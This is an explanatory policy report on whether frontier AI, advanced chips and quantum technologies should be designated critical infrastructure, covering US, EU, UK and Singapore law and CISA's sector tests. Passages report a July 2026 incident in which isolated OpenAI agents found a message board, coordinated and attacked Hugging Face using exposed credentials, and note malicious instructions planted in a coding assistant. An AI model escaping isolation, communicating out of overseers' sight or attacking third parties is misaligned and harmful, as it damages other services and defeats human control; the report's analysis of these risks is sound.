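# Should frontier AI and quantum technologies be governed as strategic infrastructure?

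## What would it mean to govern a technology as strategic infrastructure?

Strategic infrastructure is a policy label for a technology that a state protects, supervises or builds up because its security or economy depends on it. States have long treated electricity grids, banks, ports and telephone networks this way. Governments are now deciding whether to do the same for frontier AI, the advanced chips it runs on, and quantum technologies. No single statute confers the status, so a government has to choose among several kinds of law written at different times for different purposes. People who argue about "infrastructure status" for AI often have different laws in mind.

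### The technologies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build and run them. A developer trains such a model on huge quantities of text, code and images, adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until its output becomes useful. Customers then send it requests, which the company's computers answer. By the end of 2026, such models are ordinary commercial products. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 proposal by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the President designate AI as critical infrastructure, cites a 2025 survey in which 51 percent of professional programmers used AI tools every day. The newest systems also work as agents, running programs and using websites by themselves to reach a goal the user sets.

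Advanced chips are the leading-edge processors and memory that train and run large AI models. A training run spreads its arithmetic over many thousands of them in a data centre. Factories mass-produce these chips, so the technology is mature, but only a handful of companies can make them. Policymakers therefore treat them mostly as a supply problem.

Quantum technologies control the quantum states of atoms, photons or circuits. They include computers, sensors and communication links, which are at different stages of development. A quantum computer could in principle finish certain calculations that no ordinary machine could, including those that would break much of today's encryption, but existing machines make too many errors to do so. Quantum sensors rely on how readily quantum states shift with gravity, magnetism or time. The oldest of them, atomic clocks, are already used on navigation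 satellites. Quantum communication links send encryption keys as single photons, which an eavesdropper cannot read without leaving traces. Companies sell the equipment, but it still works only over limited distances. According to InfoCom's *Κομισιόν* (2026), the EU Quantum Act that the European Commission proposed on 25 November 2026 would set up research contests for fault-tolerant computers, which correct their own errors as they run, and for navigation without satellites. This suggests that neither is ready to buy.

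Post-quantum cryptography is encryption that runs on ordinary computers, not a fourth quantum technology. Cryptographers chose its mathematics to withstand attacks from a future quantum computer. It matters before such a computer exists because a spy can copy encrypted files today and decrypt them once one is built.

### What the law means by critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is a legal category that each jurisdiction defines differently. Congress enacted the U.S. definition in October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks. *Critical infrastructures protection* (42 U.S.C. 5195c) defines it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

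Congress set no limit on what could qualify as critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress ordered tighter procedures in 2007, and by May 2021 a separate list of priority assets held 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top tier. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, written in early 2024, attributes the breadth to the purpose of the American sectors, which officials created to gather and share information about threats. Broad sectors do little harm for that purpose, it argues, but they cause problems when legislators use them as the basis for regulation, because they include perfume makers and casinos. The database's history supports Mercatus on the breadth, but it doesn't show whether regulators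 could narrow the scope later, as they were trying to do for cyber-incident reports when Mercatus wrote.

European law defines critical infrastructure by the service it supports. Under the European Union's directive on the resilience of critical entities, in force since January 2023, critical infrastructure is whatever is necessary to provide an essential service, meaning one that is crucial for vital functions of society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. A company takes on duties under the directive only when a member state names it a "critical entity". Member states had until 17 July 2026 to do this. A state can name only companies with infrastructure on its territory, so an AI company that serves European customers from computers on another continent would be hard to include.

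In Britain, critical national infrastructure is a government classification, not a statutory one. According to *Contact Us*, a page from the National Protective Security Authority, which advises on guarding such sites, it covers assets, systems, processes and the workers who run them, where "loss or compromise" could do major damage to essential services or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The page lists fourteen sectors, including data centres, though it gives the total as thirteen. The UK government added data centres on 12 September 2024 and said the change would let it support operators in a crisis. Industry representatives described the announcement as more a statement of intent than a change with immediate effect, according to The Record's *UK designates the data center sector part of its 'Critical National Infrastructure'*.

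### Three legal routes

Designation is the official act that places a sector, company or asset in a legal category. Most people who use the term are thinking of laws that protect and supervise operators. Governments designate operators under these laws according to the harm that would follow if their service failed. Under the EU directive, a government considers how many people use the service, how much other sectors depend on it, how severe and lasting the effects of a failure would be, the operator's market share, the area affected, and whether users have alternatives. A designated operator has nine months to assess its risks and one more month to put protective measures in place, from access controls and staff vetting to alternative suppliers, and describe them in a resilience plan. It must report a serious disruption within 24 hours of noticing it. Banks and digital infrastructure are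 exempt from most of these duties because other EU laws cover them.

Some legislators use a data centre's size as a proxy for the harm its failure could cause. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had reached the Report Stage in the House of Lords by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It would make a data centre an essential service if its computers can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner runs it only for its own use, and would put Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* adds that foreign operators would have the same duties if they deliver the service in the UK. In defence of the bill, the UK government notes that 62 percent of large British businesses rely on data centre services, and that one failure that disrupted patient care cost a hospital trust £1.4 million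 in unplanned technology spending. Singapore's parliament passed a similar law on 7 October 2026. According to the Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*, it covers data centres above 10 megawatts or 100 million Singapore dollars a year in local revenue, which includes about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres. Their operators will need licences, and the regulator can fine them up to a tenth of their Singapore turnover.

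The United States requires far less of its infrastructure operators than Singapore, where designation can bring licences and fines. It sorts operators into 16 sectors, which do not include AI, and each sector has a lead agency known as a Sector Risk Management Agency. Partnerships between companies and these agencies are voluntary, so designation can amount to an invitation to share information. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended coordination arrangements that had supported the partnerships since 2006. A replacement was still under consideration in early 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

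Another body of law addresses supply-chain dependency, which is reliance on so few suppliers or countries for an input that losing them would cause serious harm before anyone could find a substitute. This law can apply before anything has failed, because supply is concentrated or because of a supplier's nationality, and it binds buyers more than makers. Officials usually begin by mapping who supplies what. They then ban particular vendors, review contracts, order diversification, or impose a sovereignty requirement, which bars suppliers controlled by a foreign owner or subject to foreign law from serving certain customers. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported in August that ministers might use the British bill to stop essential services from buying from risky vendors. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*,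 said the government's amendments could also force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. The EU's proposed Quantum Act would have officials identify critical suppliers and components, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026).

Finally, industrial policy builds capacity with public money, permits and procurement. A government uses it when it judges that the country has too little of something. Most of the binding rules fall on the government's own officials: planners must give weight to a project, and grid managers must move it up the queue. Companies take part voluntarily and accept conditions in return for support. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing of 23 November, describes this approach in Britain, where the government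 estimates that the country will need about 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and has about 2. It has named five AI Growth Zones, where data centres will get faster grid connections and lower energy bills. Councils in England must give substantial weight to the national need for data centres when they decide planning applications, and a developer can opt to have a minister decide instead. Jobs are a weak argument for these measures, since one £10 billion campus in Northumberland should employ 400 people on site once it is running. The case has to rest on the value of having the computing power in the country.

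### One building under all three

Suppose a company builds a 600-megawatt data centre in a British growth zone, fills it with imported chips and uses it to train its next model. The site already belongs to a critical national infrastructure sector because it is a data centre. If the bill passes in its current form, Ofcom will supervise it. If the vendor amendments pass as Lord Holmes describes them and cover chips, the Cabinet Office may have to approve the chip purchase. Meanwhile, other officials are trying to speed up the project's grid connection.

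These aims conflict in practice. Growth-zone officials succeed when the building fills up quickly, which requires buying from the few companies that can deliver. Every rack they help install adds to the dependency that the officials who vet suppliers are trying to reduce. Britain could reach its 6-gigawatt estimate and rely more on foreign chipmakers than before. A resilience regulator wants a second supplier, but for leading-edge chips there may hardly be one, so banning a risky vendor can leave the operator more exposed to the vendors that remain. The aims also conflict over power. Clark and colleagues report that under the voluntary Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, "exceptionally strategic" sites may run on their own generators, such as gas turbines, while they wait for the grid. The computers start working sooner, but the building has no grid connection to fall back on.

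Supervising a training centre for continuity is also odd, because an outage there only delays a model, whereas an outage at a data centre that hosts hospital records harms patients within the hour. The bill's threshold in megawatts covers both. With a training centre, a government would worry about who might steal the model and what the model might do.

### Harm from stopping and harm from acting

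Much of the debate over AI as infrastructure depends on the difference between harm from a service that stops and harm from a service that keeps running. In February 2021, ice storms crippled the Texas power grid, and by the official estimate 246 people died. The harm came from the loss of service. The same month, according to the Mercatus Center, intruders entered the control system of a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, and raised the sodium hydroxide in the water from 100 parts per million to 11,100, though a former city manager has since blamed an employee's mistake. The danger there came from what the plant was doing while the water kept flowing. Staff noticed before anyone was harmed.

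Legislators wrote most infrastructure law to address the kind of harm seen in Texas. The American definition depends on "incapacity or destruction", and Congress's accompanying policy is that any disruption be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect". The EU directive defines an incident as an event that disrupts or could disrupt an essential service, and officials judge its seriousness by the users affected, the duration and the area. By that measure, an AI model that answers every customer without a fault but helps one of them make a poison has caused no incident.

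A case in July 2026 showed the gap. According to Mondaq, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of them carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the incident did not require an outage there.

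The two harms call for nearly opposite remedies. A regulator guarding against stoppage wants backups, spare capacity and a quick restart, but somebody must be able to switch off a system that is doing damage. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed adding a "kill switch" to the British bill so that the state could intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted, and Mondaq quotes its reply: "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Each side was right about the harm it had in mind. The disagreement gets harder to resolve as hospitals and banks come to rely on a model, because their reliance strengthens the case for treating it as infrastructure and makes switching it off more disruptive.

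The line between harm from a system's actions and harm from its loss is not always clear. The British definition includes sites that matter only because they could hurt people, such as nuclear and chemical plants, and it covers "compromise" as well as loss. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries about a case in between, in which an attacker corrupts an AI system that still seems to work. And one system's harmful actions often stop another from working. If an AI agent knocked out part of a power grid, the grid operator would have an incident in the EU sense and would have to report it within a day. But the directive would not require the company behind the agent to explain what its system had done. The British government has started on this problem. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October 2026 it tabled an amendment intended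 to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen, with the detail to follow in later regulations.

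## Does frontier AI meet the tests for critical infrastructure?

Frontier AI meets parts of the American test for a new critical infrastructure sector, but the evidence is weakest on the most important part, the harm a disruption would cause. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the test in 2021, and the President decides whether to designate a sector. No president had designated AI by September 2026, according to SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*.

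### The test

The test comes from a review that Congress ordered. In its report to the President, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) listed five questions for CISA to ask about any proposed sector:

1. Does it describe a logical collection of assets, systems or networks?
2. Does it provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
3. Could disruptions have debilitating effects on security, the national economy, or public health or safety?
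4. Does it face risks that existing policies and governance structures don't fully address?
5. Do the organisations in it need to maintain a partnership beyond any they already have?

CISA should recommend a new sector if officials answer yes to all five questions after consulting other agencies and the industry. The department also called the process "not a fixed algorithm", because the discussion might produce another solution.

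Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that wants AI designated, condenses these questions into four criteria: a coherent sector, debilitating harm if disrupted, a gap in existing governance, and a benefit from coordination. Its harm criterion is stricter than CISA's, because it asks whether disruption "would" be debilitating rather than whether it "could" be. Its coordination criterion is looser. CISA asked whether companies need a partnership they don't already have, while the group asks whether the sector would meaningfully benefit from one, as almost any industry would from free intelligence about threats.

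Frontier AI could be added to an existing critical infrastructure sector instead of getting its own. By the Department of Homeland Security's count, the federal government changed its list of critical infrastructure at least 12 times between 1996 and 2021. The Secretary of Homeland Security created a critical manufacturing sector in 2008, but in 2017 the government put election systems in the existing sector for government facilities.

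### Is AI one sector?

Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the AI sector as the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. It divides the sector into four components: the models and their software, the data centres and hardware that run them, the design and manufacture of the chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Other infrastructure counts as part of the sector if it is built for AI computing or becomes an inherent part of it. A transmission line to an AI campus would therefore belong to both the energy and AI sectors.

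One objection is that the definition is too broad, since it covers a chip factory, a research laboratory, a power line and a company that resells access to a chatbot. Losing the factory would slow supply over the following months or years, while losing a data centre would stop a service immediately. The group replies that an attack on one component can spread to the others, so someone has to look at the whole chain. It also proposes that CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, decide which companies count by assessing individual systems' capability, intended use and possible effect on health, safety and security. This is reasonable, but it leaves officials to set the sector's boundary after the President has created the sector. Companies complained about the same uncertainty when Congress based its cyber-incident reporting law on the existing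 sectors.

Another objection is that the information technology sector already covers AI. The Mercatus Center places data centres in that sector, and CISA is the sector's lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, who expects that at least frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that AI faces unique threats. Attackers can poison the data a model learns from, steal its weights, or query it enough to train an imitation on its answers, which is known as distillation.

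Those threats are real, but they are a weak argument for a separate sector, because the department's report defines sectors by function and states that they are "not distinctions of different types of risk". AI's function is hard to define, since the same model may write software for one customer and summarise intelligence for another. Information technology is just as general and has its own sector, so generality doesn't rule AI out, but it does make AI look like a subsector of information technology.

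CISA also published a list of 55 National Critical Functions in 2019 to address risks that cross sectors. These are activities so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating. The list focuses on what a system does for the country, whichever sector owns it. "Corruption" also covers an AI system that keeps running after an attacker has tampered with it, a danger the five questions miss.

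### Use and dependence

The harm criterion requires evidence of what would stop if AI became unavailable. Most published figures are counts of users, which don't show this, because a company can use a tool every day and lose little when it goes down for an afternoon.

In finance, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 Treasury report finding that banks had relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade. Banks do depend on this software, but it predates today's general-purpose models, so an outage at a frontier developer would probably not stop it. The group's evidence on energy has the same problem. Grid operators and researchers have long used machine learning to analyse readings from sensors and meters, according to a 2024 Department of Energy report. Generative AI has added uses in planning and permitting, where a delay is unlikely to cause a blackout.

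In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. Customs officers use AI to analyse border crossings, and the Food and Drug Administration uses it to help review drug applications. Federal AI contracts reportedly grew by almost 150 percent, to $675 million, between August 2022 and August 2023. That spending figure is three years old, and none of these numbers shows whether an agency could do its work without the software.

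The figures on programming are larger but have similar limits. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, claimed in February 2023 that the tool wrote an average of 46 percent of code. Microsoft's chief executive put AI's share of his company's code at up to 30 percent in April 2025. The group cautions that both companies have an incentive to give high estimates. One of its footnotes also weakens its case by citing a 2025 study linked to MIT, in which 60 percent of the organisations surveyed had evaluated business-grade generative AI tools but only 5 percent had put one into production. All these figures are old for a field that changes within months, and they probably understate current use. But if every coding assistant failed tomorrow, programmers would work more slowly and existing software would keep running.

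Coding tools could do more damage by working badly than by going offline. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The incident is good evidence that one supplier's mistake can reach many customers without an outage.

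The evidence is thinnest for health care. The group mentions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses medical images with AI, but does not measure how far hospitals rely on frontier models. Federal policy may increase that reliance. Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) reports that, under an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A small hospital that uses a model for its security monitoring may have nobody to take over when the model fails.

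The strongest evidence comes from the military. In 2026 the Deputy Secretary of War made Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI software for commanders, a formal "program of record" that the department intends to build into its command systems. The armed forces have used AI on classified data to find targets in Iran, and the group cites a Washington Post report that put Claude, Anthropic's model, at the centre of that campaign. Losing such a system during an operation could get people killed. But the United States already has a critical infrastructure sector for companies that supply its armed forces, the defence industrial base, with the Pentagon as lead agency. Military dependence is a reason to protect those suppliers, but it doesn't establish that civilian life depends on the same models.

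Three measurements would be better evidence than all these surveys: how long an operator can work without the model, whether its staff can take over, and how many other operators would lose the same supplier at the same moment. Americans for Responsible Innovation offers none of them. Dependence could still be high, because organisations often discover it only when something breaks. Few people would have listed billing software as critical infrastructure before May 2021, when criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut the pipeline for several days, drivers queued for petrol and prices surged.

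### What happens when a supplier fails

Only a few companies build the foundation models that other AI products run on, and they train them on much of the same data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same model or algorithm, and warns that their failures may then coincide. Customers can move to a rival if one developer's service goes down, but moving may not help if the models share a flaw, so these two risks of concentration need different remedies.

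The main reason to doubt that an AI outage would be debilitating is that customers can often switch to another company's model, and some software does this automatically. But customers need to have tested the replacement beforehand, because two models may respond differently to the same instruction. The other company also needs spare computing capacity. Because there are so few large developers, those still running might have to absorb a large share of the market within hours, and nobody has shown that they could.

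Critics can also point out that staff did all this work until recently and could do it again. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. It cites a 2012 review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military, which found that human oversight declines when an automated system supplies a recommendation. The review is more relevant to a corrupted model whose users stop checking it than to an outage, because a doctor who checks a machine carelessly may still be able to read the scan without it. Staff could probably take over most office tasks today, but this will become harder as companies let agents run whole processes and stop employing people who know how to do them.

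In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and its state media described the target as "the enemy's technological infrastructure". Johnson reports that Iran used drones, that Ukrainian drones hit the large Russian online retailer Wildberries, and that the attacks disrupted critical internet services.

The Gulf strikes are the group's best evidence that a hostile state will treat cloud computing as a military target, but they are poor evidence of dependence on AI, because the group doesn't report how long the sites were down and names no bank, hospital or agency that lost an AI service. Amazon Web Services rents computers for all kinds of purposes, so a strike on its buildings interrupts ordinary websites and databases along with any AI models that run there. Data centres are therefore worth protecting whether or not AI is designated a critical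 infrastructure sector. An American designation would also have done little to defend data centres in the Emirates.

Much of the remaining evidence on disruption concerns other sectors. The group warns that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, that large transformers are often lightly secured and can take months or years to replace, and that traffic from many data centres passes through a few exchange points. An attack on a transformer would be an attack on the energy sector, which already has a lead agency. The group also claims that losing 0.1 percent of data packets can stall a training run, but its source is a blog post about an Nvidia professional certification, and a stalled run delays a future model without cutting off any current user.

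### The governance gap and the value of coordination

The claim that existing rules leave a gap is easier to defend. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks AI companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but compliance is voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*. CISA was also preparing binding directives under the order, which apply to federal agencies. A White House memorandum of April 2026 told agencies to work with companies against large-scale distillation campaigns. None of these measures requires developers to protect their model weights to a particular standard.

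A proposal can meet the harm criterion with one set of risks and the governance criterion with another, when the same risk should meet both. Stolen weights can give a rival state a copy of an expensive model, but the original keeps working and its customers notice nothing. Drone strikes and power cuts do interrupt services, although existing critical infrastructure sectors already cover most of the buildings and cables involved. An attack that disabled a widely used model or corrupted its answers across many services might meet both criteria, but no such attack has yet caused national harm.

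The argument for coordination is that developers have good commercial reasons to protect their own systems but don't monitor everyone else's. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents carried out 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days and used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other public services, according to SC Media. A shared channel might have helped the affected companies connect those events sooner. Johnson reports that designated sectors can also get incident response, security software and live threat intelligence from the government, often for free.

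How much government partnerships achieve is uncertain. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that CISA and its predecessors had no reliable data on how well such programmes encouraged companies to invest in national resilience. HSToday reported that officials at the agencies responsible for existing sectors named voluntary company participation and little or no dedicated funding as obstacles. The GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended that CISA set deadlines for helping those agencies carry out their duties, and the GAO's page still listed the recommendation as open. AI companies would join a system with known weaknesses, and the Department of Homeland Security dismantled parts of that system in March 2025.

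Companies have also formed their own partnership, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. It had nearly 50 members, including information technology firms, before it added chief executives from six more sectors on 25 November 2026. According to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, it published guidance the same day on preparing for AI-driven cyber threats. The alliance weakens the case for a new government forum to help companies defend themselves against AI-assisted attackers. But its guidance is for businesses facing those attacks, and AI developers still need a way to share information about protecting their models.

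Washington's internal politics could reduce the gain further. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA to lead the AI sector, but CISA is not on the White House's AI task force, Geller (2026) reported on 2 November in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. Hayden predicts a bureaucratic turf war over any formal lead for AI security.

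### Why Washington refused space and the bioeconomy

Two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy (the industries built on biotechnology), have already been through this process. The 2021 report described an "opportunity" to designate both, subject to a further review. Later accounts sometimes describe this as a recommendation to create the sectors, as The Cipher Brief's *The Biden Administration Left Space Vulnerable to Cyberattack* does for space, but the report recommended only that officials evaluate both.

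Supporters of making space a critical infrastructure sector had a serious case. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, argued that adversaries had already attacked space systems and that other critical sectors relied on them. It also cited the systems' unusual physical and technical characteristics and the amount of American ground equipment abroad. The White House had been unenthusiastic. Chris Inglis, then its National Cyber Director, had answered "I don't think so" when asked whether space would become the seventeenth sector, according to README's *Space hacking risks pose cyber policy test for Biden admin*.

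President Biden signed a new memorandum on critical infrastructure on 30 April 2024 and kept the 16 sectors unchanged. A senior official said making space a separate sector did not make sense at the time because "space is really a part of so many different sectors" (Nextgov, *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update*, 2024). The administration said it would revisit the question, including whether to make space a subsector. Officials also did not consider the bioeconomy's risks unique enough for a new sector, according to a Wired report quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

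The recommendation came from a council of 30 departments and agencies that decides by consensus, which may also have affected the outcome. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* presents the council's unanimity as an achievement because it was the first agreement on the sectors since 2013. The Cipher Brief article blames the consensus rule for the refusal, because a body that needs everyone's consent rarely proposes anything bold. If that is right, the refusal shows less about the merits of a space sector than about how hard it is to add any sector.

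Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks AI can succeed where both candidates failed. It says the government passed over space because regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission already covered its main functions, while no comparable authority governs AI. But the official gave Nextgov a different reason, which was that space was spread across many sectors. AI is spread at least as widely, and the group's own arguments support the official's objection. The group describes AI as "interwoven with public and private services", and Jessica Maksimov, a co-author of its proposal, told Johnson that AI would be so prevalent in finance, energy and government that it needs a lead agency able to coordinate with all of them.

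The reason for refusing the bioeconomy is less of an obstacle to designating AI. Officials looking for unusual risks would find them, because model theft by distillation and poisoned training data have no close equivalent in most industries. If officials apply both reasons consistently, they would probably treat AI as a distinctive risk inside several sectors, which again favours a subsector or a cross-sector programme. The refusals don't bind a later president, who can change the list with a new memorandum.

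### Testing a developer, a data centre and a hospital tool

CISA's questions apply to sectors, so testing a company means asking whether businesses of its kind could form a sector. Suppose 400 hospitals use AI software to draft patients' discharge notes. Ten software companies supply 40 hospitals each, and eight of the ten send their requests to the same frontier model. The model's developer rents its computers from a large data-centre operator.

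| Criterion | Model developer | Data-centre operator | Hospital tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent sector | Yes: a few companies do similar work | Yes | No: it fits within health care |
| Debilitating harm | Possible, with little civilian evidence so far | Plausible for the largest sites | Unlikely from one tool |
| Governance gap | Yes, especially for protecting weights | Small: information technology already covers it | Mostly at the company that supplies the model |
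| Gain from coordination | Probable | Some, through its existing sector | Small |

If one tool fails, staff at 40 hospitals write their own notes and patients wait longer to go home. The tool doesn't come close to meeting the harm criterion, and health care already has a lead agency, the Department of Health and Human Services. The result might change if the software read emergency scans overnight, but even then one vendor's failure would harm only its customers.

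A failure at the developer would affect 320 hospitals at once, along with all its customers in other industries. The developer is therefore the right place to measure dependence, even though no hospital buys from it directly. Whether the failure would be debilitating still depends on what the hospitals use the model for and whether the eight software companies have a second model ready. A regulator could collect these facts, and they would be more useful than another survey of how many people use AI.

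The data-centre operator has the strongest claim to be critical, because its failure would stop both the model and many unrelated services. It also has the least need for a separate AI sector, because it already belongs to the information technology sector. Designating it again would add a second label and possibly a second lead agency.

The President could leave the list of sectors unchanged and single out individual developers. The 2024 memorandum requires CISA to identify "Systemically Important Entities", critical infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could have nationally significant, cascading effects. An earlier version of the list had about 500 entities, whose names the government kept secret. The Mercatus Center prefers to base regulation on a narrow list like this rather than on broad sectors. Such a list would let officials select the two or three developers that many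 hospitals, banks and agencies rely on and leave out thousands of companies that merely use their models. A developer would first have to count as critical infrastructure, but it could do so as part of the information technology sector. Because the definition covers malfunction, officials could also consider the damage a model might do while still running.

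## What would designation change, and what do existing laws already cover?

If a US president designated AI as critical infrastructure, developers would get a lead agency, places on government councils and free security help, but almost no duties enforceable in court. The European Union and Australia already impose binding duties on many data centres and cloud providers, and a British bill would add data centres to the country's existing law. A company that offers only a model and rents the computers that run it is a borderline case under most of these laws.

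### After the President signs

A president could designate AI through a memorandum that adds it to the list of critical infrastructure sectors, or places it within an existing one, and names its lead agency. Congress doesn't have to approve. The Federal Senior Leadership Council, the group of agencies that in 2024 recommended leaving the list unchanged, would probably advise first. Its charter (CISA, 2024) makes it responsible for reviewing the list with the Secretary of Homeland Security.

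The lead agency would then take on duties that Congress set out in a January 2021 defence law. It would have to assess the sector's risks, share information about threats and help companies prepare for emergencies, though companies could decline the help.

Much of the practical work happens in councils, and for nearly two decades each sector had two. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes a sector coordinating council of owners, operators and trade associations, and a government council that the lead agency chaired jointly with the Department of Homeland Security. Companies could describe their weaknesses frankly because CIPAC, the department's framework for council meetings, exempted those meetings from a law that opens federal advisory bodies to the public.

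Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. According to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, the oil and gas industry then stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until the department could restore legal protections. An AI sector created that spring would have had a lead agency but no legally protected forum for talking to it.

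### A council without a designation

On 1 July 2026 the department launched a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which CISA runs. Smart Cities Dive reports that it will last two years and that the department can renew it for two-year terms without limit.

ANCHOR-CI has councils for designated sectors, cross-sector problems, regions and particular industries. The industry councils matter most for AI because they serve businesses that span several sectors or fit none of them (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, written by a former head of CISA's chemical-security office, lists cloud providers, data centre operators and advanced technology firms among the industries that have not fit naturally into the sector system.

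AI developers fit that description, so CISA could set up a council for them without a presidential memorandum. It could also add developers one at a time, because its director can appoint extra members to a council. This weakens the case for designation, because CISA's test for a new sector includes whether its companies need a partnership they don't already have, and the agency has been able to offer one since July 2026. Designation would still add permanence. A secretary could let ANCHOR-CI lapse in 2028 or abolish it sooner, as Noem abolished its predecessor, whereas the lead agency's duties are in statute.

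CISA also has more control over the new councils than it had over the old ones. Industries used to choose their own representatives. Now, according to FDD, lead agencies can recommend members, but CISA's director has the final say. FDD thinks this could help CISA convene people quickly in response to a threat, without waiting for an industry to reach consensus. HSToday's article suggests it could also make meetings less candid and add bureaucracy. Edwards still describes the sector councils as self-organised and self-governed, which is hard to reconcile with HSToday's account that CISA must approve their leaders as well as their members. The bylaws may clarify this, since the notice that created ANCHOR-CI left out many of the procedures in CIPAC's charter.

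Commentators also disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. FDD writes that it does, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections. The notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, does exempt ANCHOR-CI from the open-meetings law, but closing a meeting to the public doesn't protect a company from a regulator or a lawsuit over what it disclosed there. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health industry's threat-sharing organisation, told Smart Cities Dive that the government needs to deal with the legal exposure that often stops companies from sharing information. An AI developer would have the same worry about warning its rivals that someone had stolen its model's weights.

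### What is voluntary and what binds

Most of what designation offers is optional. Besides incident response and threat intelligence, Johnson lists continuity planning and access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, the federal programme for monitoring networks. Designation also influences which industries government departments prioritise when resources are short. A large developer with its own security team may gain little from free software, but more from classified warnings about foreign spies, which it can't buy.

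The binding rules in designated sectors come from statutes separate from the designation. Congress had given the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, but let that power expire in July 2023. The department lost its power to inspect the plants, even though chemicals stayed on the list of critical infrastructure sectors. After the attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration used its existing authority over transport security, which doesn't depend on the sector list, to order major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents.

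No comparable statute covers AI developers. A president would need Congress to create a lasting system for requiring minimum security for model weights, licensing developers, inspecting them, fining them or ordering them to take dangerous models offline. Companies that want immunity for sharing information would also need Congress, since a memorandum can't remove a customer's right to sue. CISA's binding directives to federal agencies could still affect developers indirectly, because agencies can write security terms into their contracts whether or not AI is a designated sector.

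### The incident-reporting law

The closest thing to a general duty is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022. Companies it covers would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. These duties were not in force in November 2026. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, missed its September 2026 target for finishing it, and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). On 9 November, CISA released a more detailed reporting form, which most private companies fill in voluntarily.

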